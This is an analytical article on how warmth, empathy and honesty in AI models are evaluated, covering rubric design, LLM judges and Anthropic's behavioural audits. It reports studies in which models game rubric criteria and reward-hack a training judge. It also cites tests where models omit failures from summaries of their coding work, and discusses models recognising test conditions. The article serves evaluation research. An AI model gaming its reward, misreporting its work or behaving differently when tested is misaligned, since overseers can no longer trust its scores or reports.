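The two results don't necessarily conflict. The newer study used smaller models and about ten times as many conversations, so retraining itself may have done more damage. The study also doesn't fully rule out harm from warmth. When the researchers trained on data closer to the tests, warm replies lowered all three models' scores on an honesty test of whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it states elsewhere. The scores fell from .50 to .27, from .31 to .22 and from .68 to .55, though with only 125 questions, the smallest drop could be chance. Models trained to vary their tone with the task did better than the warm ones in every case.

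Whatever caused the drop in accuracy, a warmth or empathy score would not have revealed it. In the October study, warm retraining on the general conversations raised Llama's average score for counselling replies from 3.47 to 4.28, while its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 74% to 65%. A developer who rewards warmth therefore needs to measure accuracy separately, using questions with known answers. In some of these questions, the user should express sadness or a false belief, because the original study found the largest gaps there.

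Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement. The October study offers early evidence on rewards from a single training run. A reward centred on empathy raised one small model's empathy but weakened its factual recall and honesty. The reward also included terms for length and general quality, but these evidently didn't protect accuracy.

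### Replies that satisfy the criterion but not its purpose

Scoring each quality separately can still fail if a model learns to satisfy the wording of the criteria without serving their purpose. To find such replies, Roy and colleagues had one language model write 500 replies for each criterion, all intended to score highly while violating the criterion's purpose. A second model scored them from 0 to 10. A third, which couldn't see those scores, judged whether each reply that got 7 or more had violated the purpose.

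The attempts succeeded 46.4% of the time with rubrics that the researchers derived from people's preferences between replies. In a check, human raters agreed with 72.7% of the violations that the third model identified, so the true rate may be closer to 34%. The criteria covered general reply quality, not empathy, and a better attacker might succeed more often.

Higher agreement between judges didn't make a rubric harder to fool. Roy and colleagues compared six methods of producing rubrics, and the one with the lowest agreement (.32) was fooled least often, 30% of the time. Another, with much higher agreement (.56), was fooled 52% of the time.

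The draft rubric for the reading glasses also has this weakness. A reply scores 2 on invitation if it "asks an open question about something she wrote". "What are the frames like?" qualifies but does nothing to help her talk about her father. "Nobody will ever care about you as much as I do" would score 2 on concern because it expresses care in words beyond a stock phrase, although it could discourage her from turning to other people.

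Roy and colleagues repair criteria by adding exclusions, score caps, examples of false positives and rules that stop a strength from offsetting a serious fault. For invitation, the evaluator could exclude questions about incidental details. For concern, the score could be capped at 0 if the reply tries to make her dependent on the chatbot. These repairs barely changed agreement between judges (.531 to .519). They reduced the attack success rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, which is still too high for rewriting the criteria to be enough.

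Models can learn to exploit such weaknesses during training even when nobody is looking for them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to answer medical and science questions, rewarding it for the weighted share of criteria it met. They regularly checked whether three stronger judges agreed when the training judge marked a criterion as newly met. With a weak training judge, the share of these judgments on medical questions that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

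About a third of the false credits came from the judge treating something the reply only implied as if it were stated. A judge that infers understanding from a caring tone makes the same kind of mistake. Another third came from criteria with several parts, where the judge gave credit even though the reply met only some of them. This is one more reason to put a single idea in each criterion.

A better judge didn't solve every problem. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric and the original when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise, because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included. An empathy rubric that rewards naming feelings, expressing care and asking questions could similarly produce replies that always do all three, even when the user doesn't want them.

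A training reward for the reading-glasses dimensions therefore needs some protection against dishonesty and manipulation. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) handles critical violations, such as repetitive text, separately from the other criteria. Dishonesty and manipulation could be critical violations here. But if every attempt at a message falls below the minimum and gets 0, the closest attempt gets no more reward than the worst. One solution is to reward replies below the minimum only for honesty, and to add credit for understanding, concern and invitation once they reach it.

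The developer also has to check progress with something other than the training judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the model every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. If only the training judge's scores keep rising, the model is probably learning only to score well with that judge. Both judges may still overrate replies with a kind tone, so people should rate some of the replies too. Pulipaka and colleagues advise against using their own judge as a reward, because a model trained on it would learn that judge's interpretation of the ten rules, and the benchmark would no longer be an independent test.

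## Checking published AI character evaluations

Someone outside a company who wants to know whether a model's warmth and wisdom scores measure different things usually has only the published description to go on. Six questions cover most of what to look for:

- Are the definitions distinct?
- Who rates, and who built the judges?
- Do raters agree on each dimension, and not just on the rubric as a whole?
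- How closely do the dimensions correlate?
- Is there a second method, such as ratings from people or reports from users?
- Did anyone edit replies to see which scores moved?

A missing answer isn't evidence of a bad evaluation, because developers may run checks that they don't publish.

### Anthropic's eight character metrics

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes an automated behavioural audit, in which an investigator model receives a description of a scenario and acts it out with the model under test. The investigator can write the user's messages and the system prompt, insert replies that the tested model never gave, and rewind the conversation to try something else.

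Two investigators, Claude Mythos Preview and a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without the usual safeguards, each worked through about 1,300 scenarios, which gave about 2,600 investigations for each model evaluated. A judge then scored every investigation on several dozen dimensions, each out of 10. The main text describes a separate judge model, but according to the chart captions both investigators did the scoring, so it isn't clear how many judges there were.

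Most of the dimensions concern misuse, deception and similar dangers. Eight concern character:

| Metric | What it covers | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Good for the user | Supporting the user's flourishing | Autonomy is arguably part of flourishing |
| Supporting user autonomy | Supporting independent action and decisions | May repeat part of the metric above |
| Creative mastery | High-quality creative work | Many conversations call for none |
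| Admirable behaviour | "Wise or prosocial behavior" | Two qualities in one score |
| Fun or funny behaviour | Making the model more fun to interact with | May share a cheerful tone with warmth |
| Intellectual depth | Defaulting to more nuanced reasoning | Some questions need a plain answer |
| Warmth | A positive attitude towards the user | A warm reply can still misread the user |
| Character drift | Losing good traits in very long interactions | Depends on which traits the judge counts as good |

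The definition of admirable behaviour needs the most work. Suppose the woman who found her father's reading glasses asks whether to bring him home tonight, and a model replies, "Yes, go and get him. I'll help you plan the drive." The reply is generous, but it is reckless if he needs care during the night. If admirable behaviour is defined as "wise or prosocial", a judge could score the reply high for its intention or low for its advice.

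Warmth has a better definition, because Anthropic adds that the positive attitude can include disagreeing with the user. That helps separate it from sycophancy, which the audit scores as excessive praise or validation of bad ideas. But none of the eight metrics specifically measures how well the model understands the user, so a misreading would have to be scored under a broader metric, such as "good for the user".

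Anthropic reports that the two investigators generally led to the same results. Switching between them never turned a significant advantage for one model into a significant disadvantage. This is useful evidence that the comparisons don't depend on which investigator plays the user, but much weaker evidence about the judge. The account of the audit gives no agreement figures for individual dimensions and no correlations between dimensions.

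Feedback from people who tried the model before its release is the closest thing to a second method for measuring warmth. Some who used earlier snapshots complained of a colder tone and too much hedging. Anthropic notes that some of the feedback did not match its measurements, but gives no details about tone. A direct test would be to run the audit on the snapshots people found cold and check whether they scored lower on warmth.

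### One model best or tied on fifteen dimensions

Anthropic also rated how well Opus 4.8 follows its constitution. It used 15 dimensions at three levels of detail: the overall spirit of the document, four broad areas (ethics, helpfulness, safety and the model's attitude to its own nature), and ten specific traits, including honesty, harm avoidance and psychological security.

The researchers picked 40 areas in which the constitution calls for behavior that a generally well-behaved model might not show. For each area, an investigator built about 25 scenarios that forced a choice between that behavior and what a generally well-behaved model might do instead. This produced about 1,000 transcripts per model. Claude Opus 4.7 then scored every transcript on all 15 dimensions, from −3 for a clear violation to +3 for complete alignment.

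Opus 4.8 was the best of the four Claude models compared, or statistically indistinguishable from the best, on all 15 dimensions. This result alone doesn't show that it is better than the other three. If the four models were equally good, most differences between them would be too small to detect, and every model would be best or tied for best on nearly every dimension.

Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.8 was the strongest model on eight of the 15 dimensions, which is more informative. If the dimensions were unrelated and four models were equally good, a given model would lead on about four dimensions by chance, and on eight or more less than 2% of the time. But if all 15 scores reflected a single quality or impression, that model would have a one-in-four chance of leading on all 15. Without knowing how the scores correlate, a reader can't tell how surprising eight wins are.

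Some overlap comes from the definitions. The ethics dimension covers good judgement as well as honesty and avoiding harm, which also have their own scores. "Brilliant friend" includes giving frank and accurate information. If a model promised the woman that everyone settles into a care home within a fortnight, that sentence could lower the scores for overall spirit, ethics, honesty and brilliant friend. The overlap is reasonable in a summary at several levels of detail, but counting the four lower scores as four separate faults would be wrong.

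The meaning of 0 creates another difficulty. A transcript gets 0 if the dimension never came up, and also if the model's response was competent but unremarkable. An average near 0 could therefore come from a dimension that rarely applied or from a mediocre model. The zeros can also make unrelated dimensions look alike. Suppose two dimensions apply in the same half of the transcripts. In that half, each averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated. In the other half, both are 0. Across all the transcripts, they then correlate at

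1 / 1.125 = .89

Anyone who calculates correlations from such scores should leave out the transcripts in which a dimension didn't apply.

Anthropic's other tests of honesty suggest that even a single one of the 15 dimensions can hide important differences. They compare Opus 4.8 with Mythos Preview on narrower tasks:

| Test | Better result |
|---|---|
| Mentioning failures when summarising coding work | Opus 4.8 (left them out 3.7% of the time, against 27.6%) |
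| Rejecting false premises in factual questions | Opus 4.8 |
| Solving science and mathematics problems when the user suggests a wrong answer | Mythos Preview |
| Not contradicting its own beliefs under pressure | Mythos Preview |
| Admitting to being an AI while playing a human professional | Mythos Preview (100%, against 97%) |

Results on the science and mathematics problems also depend on ability, and the gap in the last row is small. Still, a developer would learn more from these five results than from one honesty score covering truthfulness, calibration, deception, manipulation and cowardice about stating one's views.

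### When the judge belongs to the same family

Anthropic acknowledges that the constitution scores may contain Opus 4.7's biases, and that a model could benefit from reasoning the same way as its grader. It adds that the conversations are synthetic and that the dimensions don't cover the whole constitution. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, makes a related objection to the card as a whole. The evaluators come largely from one model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique concludes that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

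Anthropic doubts that favouritism explains much of Opus 4.8's success, citing an experiment in which models rated the safety of another AI's behaviour. The models were told either that Claude had produced the transcript or that a different company's model had. All the transcripts came from a smaller Claude model. Opus 4.7 was more lenient towards transcripts labelled as Claude's, by at most 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

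The experiment is well designed, since only the claimed author changes. But a bias towards replies labelled as Claude's would help all four models in the constitution comparison, so it couldn't explain why one of them did best. The more relevant risk is that Opus 4.7 prefers replies that resemble its own, whatever the label. Anthropic deliberately excluded that preference from the experiment by using transcripts from a model that wasn't among the graders. Having another developer's model, or people, rate the same transcripts would be a better check.

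The models may also behave differently because they suspect a test. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 how likely various transcripts were to be synthetic, it easily distinguished fully simulated audit sessions from real internal ones. Suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested changed its behaviour only modestly, which is somewhat reassuring. Checking a claim about how warmly Claude treats ordinary users still requires ordinary conversations, like those Anthropic used for its value axes.

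### A drop in warmth

By September 2026 the audit had grown to about 2,100 scenarios and 4,100 investigations per model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, explains that the judge scores nearly every transcript on every dimension, leaving a dimension out only if it couldn't possibly apply. Even a conversation about personal finance gets a score for harmful sexual content. Anthropic therefore warns that many scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms and are mainly useful for comparing models. For example, a warmth score of 6 shouldn't be taken to mean that a model is fairly warm.

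The card adds two character metrics. One covers condescension, and the other, "wet blanket", combines excessively discouraging, dismissive and moralising tones. Kumar and colleagues found that LLM judges agreed least with experts on dismissiveness, so people should check a sample of these scores before anyone relies on them.

Mythos 5.1 scored worse than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on warmth, fun and "wet blanket", though it often scored better on the other character metrics. This mixed result is more informative than improvement on every metric would be, because if one general impression determined all the scores, they should have moved in the same direction.

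The ten metrics may still measure fewer than ten distinct qualities. The three that got worse all concern tone. Three others on which Claude Opus 5 beat Mythos 5.1 (user autonomy, good for the user and admirable behaviour) all concern whether the model's conduct is good. Perhaps the judge distinguishes tone from conduct and not much else. Two comparisons between models are far too few to establish this, but correlating the metrics' scores across the transcripts could test it.

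Mythos 5 was also the judge, and it rated its own replies as warmer than its successor's. It can't have favoured its own replies on every metric, because it often scored the newer model higher on others. Its warmth ratings may still have been biased towards its own way of being friendly.

The model became less sycophantic but also scored lower on warmth. Anthropic reported something similar for Claude Sonnet 5 in June. Sycophancy had decreased markedly, but "wet blanket" responses were an exception to the general progress. A model that stops praising bad ideas may become less warm, or the judge may count praise as warmth. Removing unearned praise from friendly replies and scoring them again for warmth would help distinguish these explanations.

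The definition of sycophancy also changed between the two cards. The later one mentions excessive agreement and contrition, where the earlier one mentioned validation of bad ideas. Readers should compare models within one card, where the same definitions apply, rather than across cards.

Two of the blind spots Anthropic lists in the audit are particularly relevant to character. The audit has limited coverage of very long interactions, which are the focus of the character drift metric. Most of its investigations are also in English. Anthropic's study of values in real conversations found that Claude was warmer in Hindi and Arabic, so a mostly English audit could misrepresent how Claude treats people who use those languages.

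Behavioural tests can also miss rare faults, which Anthropic considers an inherent limitation of such tests. If a model belittled a grieving user once in every 10,000 conversations, there would be only about a one-in-three chance of seeing it, even if all 4,100 investigations were about grief.

Later releases have mostly brought better scores. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best audit results of any model so far, and Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026) describes improvement over recent Claude models on nearly every measure. This could reflect many separate gains or a few broad ones, as with the 15 constitution dimensions. The audit was still in use for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the contents of Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

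The constitution rating seems to have become less prominent. Neither Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 nor the card for Mythos 5.1 has a separate section for the 15 dimensions. The Opus 5 card praises the model's adherence to the constitution, and the Mythos 5.1 card includes one audit metric for actions that clearly violate it. A single score may well be enough for tracking violations from one release to the next.

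### Comparing Claude with other developers' models

Anthropic designed its internal audit for Claude, so the scores can't show whether Claude is warmer than GPT or Gemini. For comparisons across developers, the Opus 4.8 card uses Petri 3.0, an open-source audit tool that the nonprofit Meridian Labs maintains. Meridian and the UK AI Security Institute ran 346 scenarios on each model. They averaged the scores of three judges from different companies: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

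This arrangement is better than using a single judge from the model family under test. However, the six published metrics cover only misaligned behaviour, awareness of being tested, cooperation with misuse, deception, sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. A model could avoid all of these and still be cold or dull, so the comparison does not rank models on warmth or wisdom.

Adding some character scores would be fairly easy. The *Scorer* page of Petri's documentation lists 36 default dimensions, including "admirable" and "fun or funny". Anyone with access to the models could score them on both dimensions with the same three judges. The evaluator would first have to decide what "admirable" means, or the scores for these additional models would share the ambiguity in Anthropic's metric.

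The next table applies the checklist to these four sets of scores. "No figures" means the relevant part of the system card contains none, though the evaluators may have them elsewhere.

| Question | Character, Opus 4.8 | Constitution, Opus 4.8 | Character, Mythos 5.1 | Petri 3.0 comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the definitions distinct? | Partly | No, they overlap across levels | Partly | Partly, since delusion is an extreme form of sycophancy |
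| Who rates? | Claude models, number unclear | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Mythos 5 | Three models from three developers |
| Agreement on each dimension? | No figures | No figures | No figures | No figures |
| Correlations between dimensions? | No figures | No figures | No figures | No figures |
| A second method? | Comments from pilot users | Separate tests, for honesty | None described for character | None described |
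| Edited replies? | None described | None, but a related test changed the claimed author | None described | None described |

Anthropic could fill in some of these gaps without running new conversations. In the Opus 4.8 audit, both investigators pursued each scenario, so every model has about 1,300 pairs of transcripts. Correlating the two warmth scores across these pairs would show how consistent the scores are when the same scenario leads to a different conversation.

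The pairs could also help investigate halo. As an invented example, suppose ratings of warmth and admirable behaviour correlate at .80 within the same transcript. Between the two transcripts in a pair, each rating correlates at .50 with itself, and warmth in one correlates at .25 with admirable behaviour in the other. Dividing .25 by .50 to correct for imperfect repeatability gives .50, so the overlap that persists across conversations would be much smaller than .80. The rest would have to come from something within a single transcript, such as the judge's impression of it or a user who made both qualities easier to show.

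### Research instruments for empathy

One research rubric for empathic support has nine dimensions, and the average of the scores correlates at .748 with ratings made without the rubric. The two share about 56% of their variation, which is decent convergent evidence for the average. But the correlation isn't evidence that the rubric measures nine separate qualities, because a judge that gave each reply the same score on all nine dimensions could achieve it too. To show that the qualities are separate, the individual scores would still have to pass Campbell and Fiske's comparisons.

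*MentalAlign-70k*, a collection of ratings of mental-health support, uses only two scores, one cognitive and one affective. Two scores are easier to defend than nine, and these match a familiar distinction between helping someone think through a problem and responding to how they feel. But an LLM judge's agreement with experts on both scores doesn't establish that it can distinguish between them.

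*EMPA* differs from both because it rates empathy as a process over a whole conversation. This can change which model looks better. Suppose a model's first reply to the woman only asks what went through her mind when she saw the glasses. After she answers, its second reply accurately names her guilt and comforts her. Under the draft rubric, the first reply gets 0 for both understanding and concern, although waiting may have been the right choice. A rating of the whole conversation can credit the question that made the later reply possible.

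However, a conversation also gives a judge more opportunities to form a general impression, and a good ending may make the earlier replies look wiser than they were. *EMPA* is the strongest instrument here on the last question in the checklist because of its tests with sycophantic replies and reversed user details. Those tests support its overall empathy scores, but not separate scores for understanding and warmth.

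### Using rough scores to find transcripts

Several dozen overlapping scores from one judge can be a good way to decide which transcripts to read, but they are a poor basis for a detailed profile of a model's character. Petri's judge returns a summary, reasons for its scores and quotations from the conversation. Its default list of scores includes "concerning", "needs attention" and "disappointing", which overlap too much to be treated as three distinct constructs. This overlap does little harm when choosing transcripts, because people need to read a transcript only once even if two scores flag it.

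A search can also tolerate many false alarms. Suppose 13 of 2,600 transcripts contain a reply that belittles the user, and the judge flags 80% of these along with 3% of the harmless ones. Of the roughly 88 flagged transcripts, only ten, or 12%, contain the fault, which is far too few to use the flags as a measurement. But a researcher who reads those 88 transcripts finds ten of the 13 cases. Finding ten by reading at random would take about 2,000 transcripts.

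The scores become less useful if the judge consistently misses the same kind of fault. A judge that rates a gentle tone highly may never flag the reply about everyone settling in within a fortnight, and more scores from that judge won't help. Petri's documentation advises users who write their own dimensions to check a sample of the scores by hand. That sample should include transcripts the judge didn't flag, particularly ones it rated very warm.
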